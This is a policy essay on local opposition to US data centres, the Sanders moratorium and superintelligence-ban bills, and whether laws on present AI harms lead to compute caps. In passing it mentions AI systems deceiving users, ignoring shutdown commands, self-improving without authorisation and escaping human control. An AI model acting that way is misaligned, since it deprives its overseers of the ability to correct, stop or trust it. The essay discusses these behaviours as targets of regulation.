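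Water worries people partly because they may not know how much a site uses. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes a project that used 29 million gallons in 15 months, or about 64,000 gallons a day, before low water pressure alerted the neighbours. Technology companies reply that people exaggerate the problem, and Microsoft says its newest design uses no more water than a restaurant. People also object to air pollution where operators burn gas to generate their own power. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the current movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI facility.

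An early count by Data Center Watch found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the number more than doubled in the first three months of the year, from 396 to 833 according to Fortune. Tom's Hardware gives a later figure of 843, so the growth then almost stopped.

Estimates of what these groups have achieved depend on what the researchers count. Data Center Watch found 75 projects worth about $130 billion blocked or delayed in the first quarter, and 45 worth $68 billion in the second. Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Its total was at least $260 billion by the end of September, half of it in the third quarter, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres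 and AI during the year, but this is hard to compare with the value of cancelled projects because developers spread a project's cost over several years and may build a cancelled one elsewhere.

In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the council voted unanimously against a data centre of only 27,000 square feet less than two weeks after the public had heard of it. More than 300 people came to the meeting, in a room built for 80. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or pauses on data centres. In July, New York's governor stopped issuing state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that the governor of Texas paused about 1,800 projects until auditors had assessed their effects on communities, water and the grid. Developers have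 begun to sue, and Hill County in Texas withdrew a one-year ban after one did.

A government can also address complaints about electricity bills without stopping the construction of data centres. In July, a House committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If it worked, it would remove one of the opponents' main grievances without limiting compute.

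### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the complete results in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count, also 41. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 while some results were still missing. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) gives 46 out of 47 for the midterms, but this matches a count for the whole year by Ballotpedia, an online guide to elections, reported in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026).

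Some headlines exaggerate what voters chose. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted* (2026) says all ten states voted to ban data centres, but the article counts at least six outright bans. Many of the other measures capped power, typically at 25 megawatts, or imposed a short pause, such as 180 days. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before officials approved large industrial projects.

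Limiting a data centre to 25 megawatts does little to restrict training. If 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, a site of that size could run about 25,000 of them. At full speed, they would exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours. A developer can also move to a neighbouring town. National Law Review expects demand for data centres to stay strong and rents at existing sites to rise, because the new limits protect their owners from competition.

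Jefferson Public Radio asks whether the movement is a popular revolt or NIMBYism, the wish to have developments built in somebody else's neighbourhood. The answer affects how much support a national halt would have. In an August poll for Heatmap, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, but some of them might accept one elsewhere. Better evidence comes from Ohio, where 71 per cent favoured a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an NBC exit poll, AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56 per cent of voters, but the question covered both, so the result does not show how many were thinking of their electricity bills.

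### The text of the March bill

Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the commerce committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports.

Under the U.S. Senate text, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", however much power it can draw. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the cooling or the high-powered racks that AI chips need. This second test would let officials stop a large site before its owner had run any models there.

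Existing data centres could keep training models, so the bill would restrict the supply of chips but not the size of a training run. A company that already had enough chips could still exceed the highest cap in any of the treaty proposals, though it might add few chips after that. The bill does not define "upgrading", but its definition of a data centre includes server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones could well count.

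The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensured three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and distribute the companies' wealth.
- Any later data centre leaves consumers' bills and the environment unharmed, has the consent of the communities it affects, takes no government subsidy and creates union jobs.

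One of these laws would also have to state expressly that it ends the moratorium. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions are in effect a list of demands that combines the complaints of people living near data centres with fear for humanity.

The Energy Department would also have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre's energy, water, noise, emissions and wages, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports would not include how many chips a site had or what they computed. But a compute treaty would require governments to know where their data centres are, and this bill would provide much of that information for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

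### How the bill would affect other countries

The last section of the bill would forbid exports of AI hardware to any country that lacks laws comparable to those the United States would need to end its own halt. The ban would cover chips and equipment containing them if the buyer wants them for an AI data centre or for training or running AI at scale. It would also cover resale from one foreign country to another. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* names China among the countries affected.

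This would give a national law considerable force abroad. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, so a government that wanted more of them would have a strong reason to pass the laws Congress wanted. Trager's proposed standards body relies on a similar threat, but its members would agree on the standards together, while Congress would write these alone. The list is also demanding. Britain, for example, would have to require official approval of AI products, protect workers from displacement and give communities a veto over data centres. Probably no country meets all the conditions now, so at first the clause would amount to an embargo on nearly everyone, including allies.

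The clause also has a gap, because it requires other countries to adopt comparable safeguards but not a comparable halt. If Britain passed such safeguards while Congress was still debating its own, companies in Britain could import American chips and build data centres while companies in the United States could not. The clause would not affect chips that China makes for itself, and it provides for no inspections abroad.

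### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Some outlets date the introduction to 3 September, including the Washington Examiner in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But the press release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming". The 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, announces the introduction.

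The sponsors had narrowed their definition of superintelligence by 23 September. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The change matters because on the day of the announcement OpenAI released a model that its president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. Under the early wording, prosecutors might have argued that the ban covered a product already on sale. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, but a court would find it hard to judge in advance whether a system had that ability.

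The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Such tests are easier to apply than a general definition of superintelligence, but today's models sometimes deceive their users, so a strict reading of the deception test could outlaw much of the industry.

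| | Data-centre bill, March | Superintelligence bill, September |
|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development for a time |
| **What ends the halt** | Laws on AI products, workers and data centres, plus an express repeal | Safety rules from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which end only the temporary pause |
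| **Penalties** | No fines or prison terms, but later permits could depend on compliance | Up to 20 years in prison, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| **Effect abroad** | Export ban on AI hardware for countries without comparable laws | A policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls |

The new department would have cabinet rank, and companies would have to submit plans to it before developing an advanced system. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A "corporate death penalty" usually means dissolving a company. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

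Several employees of AI companies signed in support of the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the current course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar wants Democrats to make it a top priority if they control both chambers. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he told the United Nations in September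 that "We will only encourage superintelligence".

### What moved Sanders from one bill to the other

Sanders was already warning of existential risk in a Senate speech on 25 February, a month before the first bill. In the same speech he warned of mass unemployment and inequality and proposed a ban on new data centres (Gairola, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*). The findings at the start of the March bill quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 per cent. They also quote a call by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence. Only one finding concerns the electricity a data centre uses. Sanders's office announced the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

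The best evidence of what changed is the press release of 3 September, in which Sanders's office presents the new bill as a response to "recent events", meaning the summer's incidents at AI companies. The office criticises OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover its breach. It also says that people have used AI to create new viruses, and that the companies have done little to honour earlier promises to stop if their models became unsafe. Sanders may have had other reasons that the press release doesn't give, but the timing fits this one, since he announced the bill about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

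Other explanations are guesses. Campaigners against data centres, who had already stopped many projects by September, may have persuaded Sanders that the public would support strong limits on AI. The November votes came too late to have influenced the bill. Electoral politics may also have played a part, since possible presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans in September. Most likely, Sanders already feared superintelligence and saw the data-centre campaign as a popular way to slow it, and the summer's incidents then let him propose a ban directly. If so, the local complaints explain the March bill much better than the September one, whose sponsors' summaries contain none of the earlier demands about electricity bills, jobs or local consent.

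Sanders connects opposition to data centres with a ban on superintelligence. In a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Giella reports that he described the ballot results as "an unmistakable message". The message is less clear than he claimed, because the ballot measures covered power limits, zoning and local bans, and none mentioned superintelligence. Polls on AI risk would have supported his case for a ban more directly.

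### ControlAI's objections and the supporters' best reply

ControlAI shares Sanders's fear of superintelligence, but Leahy and Alfour oppose a US-only ban on new data centres. They argue first that companies would build abroad, perhaps in the United Arab Emirates or China. As a sign that AI executives would consider moving abroad, they cite a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once suggested a bidding war for the company among world powers, including China and Russia.

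Their second argument is that companies would turn to better algorithms, and their third is that the ban would be "unilateral disarmament". Armies, scientists and programmers all use compute and today's AI, so a country that restricted them on its own would lose military and economic strength in the hope that others would follow. They think China would have no reason to follow. This objection applies to the September bill's domestic pause on advanced AI, but largely not to its ban on superintelligence itself, which Leahy and Alfour want countries to adopt without waiting for others.

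Supporters of the March bill can answer the first argument with its export ban, which Leahy and Alfour do not discuss. A company could not ship American chips to a new site in the Emirates unless the Emirates had adopted comparable laws, where its products would face official review too. The ban would not stop companies from using chips that are already abroad, but it would make moving abroad much harder.

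The reply to the second argument is weaker. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would probably slow that work too, but nobody knows by how much. Supporters can say they want a delay while Congress writes the rules, and that even a partial delay is useful.

The disarmament objection is the hardest of the three to answer. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk, which is a good argument for regulating companies but does not address what China would do. The AI Futures Project's view that Chinese companies would have less to gain from slower American ones is a better answer. The export ban also helps, because it would deny China chips as well as models to copy, but China would still gain ground with the chips it makes itself.

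Supporters could add that the United States could impose a moratorium without China's consent, which a treaty would need, and could later trade the halt for Chinese limits. The March bill is badly designed for such a trade because all its conditions for ending the halt concern American law, so China could not end the halt by accepting limits of its own.

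## Whether laws won on current harms lead to compute limits or replace them

Senator Sanders went from a bill on data centres to a bill on superintelligence in six months, but he had warned of extinction before either. So his example is weak evidence about legislators who care mainly about electricity prices or deepfakes. Campaigners disagree about what happens once such legislators have passed a law. Some expect the law to create regulators, allies and a habit of regulating AI, which later make a limit on training compute possible. Others expect it to take the place of a limit, because it satisfies the people who demanded it and uses up legislators' time while companies go on training larger models.

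### How a first law might grow

The technology founder who wants campaigners to talk less about extinction takes Britain's Online Safety Act as a model. In 2017 Molly Russell, aged 14, took her own life after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm on Instagram and other sites. Her father campaigned against the algorithm that had recommended it, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The founder thinks this turned a debate about harmful posts into one about how companies design their platforms. Parliament passed the Act in 2023. Ministers can add priority offences to it, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can extend its codes without new legislation.

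After the Grok scandal the government extended the Act to AI chatbots, and in 2026 it added a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images and a power to keep children off whole categories of service. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, and Wikipedia challenged it in court, but Parliament debated and rejected repeal. The founder concludes that a scandal can get a law passed, but only an organised public keeps it in force long enough to be extended.

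The law's scope did not grow steadily. The government's first plan, in 2019, already covered terrorism and disinformation as well as harm to children, and in 2022 ministers narrowed the bill by dropping duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults. The later extensions covered what online services show people or let them do, not how anyone trains a model. The founder expects AI law to go further and regulate training because safer chatbots and safer frontier models need many of the same measures, such as independent testing and incident reports, but calls this unproven.

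California's privacy law is a better example of a weak law leading to a stronger one. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, legislators passed it in a week in 2018 to keep a stricter version off the ballot. Voters strengthened it two years later, and about twenty states have since copied it. But campaigners there could threaten legislators with a popular vote, and nobody can do that to governments negotiating a treaty.

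A blogger who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence makes a more limited case for weak rules. The blogger argues that regulators could not enforce a ban without knowing who can train advanced AI, so they will need to monitor developers or chips in any case. Published safety tests and whistleblower protection also make it more likely that the public will hear of an alarming incident. The blogger is less sure that small laws make politicians readier to pass large ones. The best evidence the blogger found was a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of "foot in the door" experiments, which test whether people who grant a small request are more likely to grant a bigger one. The results were mixed, and some pointed the other way. The experiments also tested individuals, who do not need to assemble a majority as legislators do.

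Nearly all the weak rules on the blogger's list apply to developers or chips. California's SB 53 already requires companies to know whether a training run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and a legislature could turn that threshold into a cap by banning larger runs. A ban on nudification tools doesn't require anyone to record training compute. It could still help lead to compute limits in Europe, where the AI Office enforces both the nudification ban against companies such as xAI and the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Enforcing the ban would at least give the office's staff experience of investigating a developer.

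### How a first law might take the place of a stronger one

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a forum post, makes the substitution argument to people who fear extinction but campaign on other issues. Its example is a law against "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its safety training. OpenAI might spend $2 billion on preventing them, comply with the law, and keep building more powerful systems until one escaped control. The law would have worked as its sponsors intended without reducing the risk of extinction.

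The campaigners would then have to reopen the law. According to the post, they would have to get legislators to listen again after the bill has moved on, persuade them that a different and larger danger exists, explain why they did not mention it before, and win over everyone who supported the law for its stated purpose. A legislator who accepted a delay until models stopped helping people make biological weapons might feel cheated if the same campaigners asked for another delay on unrelated grounds once developers had solved that problem.

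This is mainly an argument against concealment, so it applies much less to a grieving parent who wants safer chatbots, or to a campaigner who mentions extinction and also supports a deepfake law. After talking to people who work in policy, the post's author later accepted that it may be fine to raise other risks first to get a meeting and then discuss extinction. A further note says the post no longer fully represents the author's views.

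In the discussion under the post, a commenter defended imperfect laws with a rough calculation. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI develops gradually, with warning incidents on the way, and a 20 per cent chance that it becomes dangerous too suddenly for small laws to help. Gradual regulation works half the time in the first case and never in the second, while a campaign for drastic measures has a 5 per cent chance in both. Gradual regulation then succeeds with probability

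0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

which is eight times as likely as the alternative. It stays ahead unless the chance of gradual development falls below 10 per cent. But the 50 per cent assumes that small laws lead to adequate ones, which is the point in dispute. If substitution cut that figure to about 6 per cent, the two strategies would be equally good.

*Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of a pause, discusses the related fear that campaigning for a pause with the wrong rationale could backfire. It accepts that this might be true in extreme cases but not in general. It adds that the public's reaction to a frightening incident will depend on which explanations and policies people have already prepared. That gives campaigners a reason to draft a compute limit now, even if the laws they can win this year are about something else.

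In Europe, the amendment that banned nudification tools also postponed the rules on high-risk uses. Substitution does not explain the delay, because the Commission had proposed it before the Grok scandal began. The popular ban may have made the package easier to vote for.

A movement can also lose control of a strong law it has won. In a discussion of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a treaty to pause the most powerful AI, one commenter passed on the worry that more skilled political operators would take over the public support such groups build. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to protect the public from railway companies, but the railways may later have used it to suppress competition. AI companies could likewise obtain a treaty exemption for "safety research" and continue their work while everyone else had to stop. The commenter still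 supports campaigning for a halt. A PauseAI organiser replied that a precisely drafted demand would make such changes easier to spot.

### What PauseAI's recruiters report

A former PauseAI organiser once believed that supporters who joined over other grievances would come to worry about extinction, much as people who turn vegan for environmental reasons often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody responded. Its several media campaigns on copyright also attracted little attention. After thinking about it for about a year, the organiser decided that extinction should be at the centre of everything PauseAI did. For instance, at a protest over Google DeepMind's failure to keep its safety commitments, protesters also used placards and speeches to explain that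 the commitments mattered because of the danger of extinction.

The failure with the artists counts against the simplest version of the stepping-stone argument, in which allies readily come to support compute limits. It is weak evidence about which message works better, because the organisers did not also try a message about extinction on the same artists. Someone who wants payment for copied drawings may also see no reason to support a treaty on superintelligence, whatever the message. In the British and American message trials, messages about extinction did badly against those about jobs and the environment.

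A founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimated in 2026 that about half of recruits care much less about extinction than about other risks or complaints. The branch keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and when somebody raises data centres, volunteers try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. The estimate is one organiser's impression, but it suggests that a group can recruit on broad worries and lobby on a single demand. It doesn't show whether those recruits later changed their minds, or whether they would stay if a government dealt with their own complaint first.

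PauseAI claims to have some evidence that people change their minds. After a London march of about 300 people in February 2026, the participating groups held a citizens' assembly. PauseAI wrote that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee disputes this, saying that each table discussed its worries, a spokesperson listed them, and the groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march started. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction.

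Putting extinction first can also put off potential supporters. One reader of the founder's argument thinks the risk of extinction is greatly exaggerated and would join a movement about harms that are already visible, but not one concerned only with extinction. Including such people can make a coalition larger, but the coalition can break up as soon as a law deals with the visible harms.

### From banning the use of gas to banning its possession

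Chemical and biological weapons provide a historical test, because governments banned their use decades before they banned possession. In 1899 several powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. When Germany attacked at Ypres in 1915, it released chlorine from cylinders, which the wording did not cover.

At a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. At France's suggestion, the delegates instead drew up a protocol against using it in war. They replaced a restriction on supply with a restriction on use, which is roughly how people who make the substitution argument expect laws on AI use to replace limits on compute.

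| Treaty | Opened for signature | What it prohibits | Years after 1925 | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Using chemical and biological weapons in war | 0 | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons | 47 | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Developing, making, keeping and using chemical weapons | 68 | Yes |

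The 1925 protocol left every state free to make and store the weapons. Many ratified it on condition that they could retaliate in kind, which gave them a reason to keep stocks. Arsenals grew for decades while the ban on use was in force. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

There is also evidence that the protocol was a stepping stone to broader bans. At the world disarmament conference in 1933, Britain proposed a ban on preparing for chemical war, but the conference failed after Germany walked out. The 1972 and 1993 conventions both reaffirm the protocol, and the 1972 convention also obliged its members to continue negotiating in good faith towards a ban on chemical weapons. None of the national AI laws described so far includes a comparable promise to negotiate a limit on training.

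But other causes probably mattered more than the protocol. Emery-Xu and his colleagues emphasise that germ weapons added little to the security of states that had nuclear ones. Britain proposed in 1968 negotiating on them separately from chemical weapons, and President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969. Agreement on chemical weapons followed Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and on the Kurdish town of Halabja in the 1980s, and then the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Iraq's attacks were already illegal under the protocol, and its failure to prevent them contributed to the later law by showing how little a ban on use could do while governments still had the weapons.

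The analogy with AI is weakest in the purpose of the laws. All three treaties dealt with the same weapons, so anyone horrified by gas attacks in 1918 had a direct reason to support the later bans. Deepfake laws and compute caps address different dangers, so a person can want one without the other. A rule against using AI to design pathogens, followed by a cap on models that can design them, would be a closer match.

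The delays are also far too long to be useful. Suppose a compute cap followed the first AI laws ten times as fast as the Biological Weapons Convention followed the Geneva Protocol. It would still take 4.7 years. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would by then have increased

4.5^4.7 ≈ 1,200-fold.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away can accept such a delay. Most supporters of a cap do not think so.

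### Autonomous weapons and the Red Lines call

Governments are now attempting a first step of this kind with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met to discuss these weapons from 2014 to 2016, and governments then set up a formal expert group. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, ahead of this November's conference, the group reached consensus on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

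Campaigners wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Governments instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The text uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

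The opponents of binding rules were the United States, Russia and Israel, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus among its 128 members, so one objection can block a decision, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains.

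Supporters of either prediction can cite this result as evidence. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says a binding instrument is still possible. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complains that governments have decided it is enough to keep talking. It will be hard to tell which of them is right until 2028, 14 years after the talks began.

The United States, which any compute treaty would need, resists a binding rule to keep humans in charge of military drones. Restrictions on a use of AI are easy to agree on when no army wants that use, as with nudification, and much harder when several do. A government that won't accept the drone rule is unlikely to give up training more powerful models.

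Some states may leave the consensus process, as they did over landmines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricted the use of mines in 1980, and governments tightened the rules in 1996, but many considered them too weak. A group of states negotiated separately and in 1997 opened a treaty for signature in Ottawa that banned possession of anti-personnel mines. A weak restriction on use had led to a ban on possession in 17 years. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A landmine ban can still protect people in the countries that accept it, but a compute cap without the United States and China would achieve very little.

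A different approach is to put both kinds of limit into one agreement. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organisations published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed, among them ten Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Their examples include limits on what people may do with AI and limits on what AI systems may be able to do:

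| Limits on uses | Limits on systems' behaviour |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Killing people without meaningful human control | Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Continuing to run after people have lost control and tried to stop them |
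| Deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human | Attacking critical infrastructure, if released without control |

The call does not endorse any particular line, and none of its examples is a compute cap. But a treaty on this pattern would cover the dangers of powerful systems rather than leave them to a later law. The organisers also want an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a compute cap would need such a body too.

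The organisers left out the word "extinction", saying that it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and that "losing meaningful human control" covers what would happen before most of the worst outcomes. This wording only partly answers the objection about hidden motives. The call openly warns that people may lose control of AI, which a deepfake bill does not. But when a reader asked whether the most important line was missing, a ban on superintelligence itself, CeSIA answered that a line on self-improvement would cover the precursors of superintelligence. Leading companies already use AI to write most of their code, so negotiators would have to decide how much human involvement makes self-improvement acceptable. Under a loose definition, companies could continue as long as a person approved the machine's decisions.

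Governments will miss the deadline at the end of this month on at least one of the listed uses, autonomous weapons, where the new mandate runs until 2028.

### What would tell the predictions apart

The prediction that laws on current harms will lead to compute limits has no deadline, so its supporters can always say the next law is still to come. To make it testable, they would have to name a date and say what counts as a next step. American states cannot sign a compute treaty, but they can regulate developers or pass resolutions urging Congress to seek a treaty.

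States that regulate AI uses seem to regulate developers as well. Illinois banned AI therapy chatbots in 2025 and passed a law in 2026 requiring yearly independent audits of the largest developers. California passed SB 53, which regulates developers, in the same session as its chatbot law, and the governor signed SB 53 first. These cases count against a strong version of the substitution argument, that a legislature can pass only one AI law. They are poor evidence that the first law caused the second, since a legislature worried about AI would probably pass both.

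A fairer comparison would be between states where a chatbot bill narrowly passed and states where one narrowly failed. Researchers could count the developer rules and treaty resolutions each state adopted over the next four years. States that passed the bill should adopt more of these if the first law leads to further limits, and fewer if it replaces them. Deepfake laws would not work for this comparison because nearly every state already has one. There may be too few close votes even on chatbot bills, so the result could easily be inconclusive.

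An experiment could test the effect on voters sooner. Researchers would tell half the participants about laws already in force on deepfakes and chatbots, then ask everyone whether they support an international cap on training. To detect a fall in support from 50 to 45 per cent by the usual standards, each group would need

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people.

Lower support for compute limits in the informed group would suggest that laws on current harms replace them, but it would not show how legislators behave. A law could also satisfy voters while giving regulators the skills to enforce stronger rules, so researchers would need to measure the two effects separately.

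Congress may also provide a test. If the Ratepayer Protection Act became law and stopped data centres from pushing up electricity bills, then under the substitution view many of the more than 800 local opposition groups would disband and support for a national halt would fall. If the groups instead took up the demand in Sanders's March bill that officials approve AI products before release, that would be the best evidence so far for the stepping-stone prediction.
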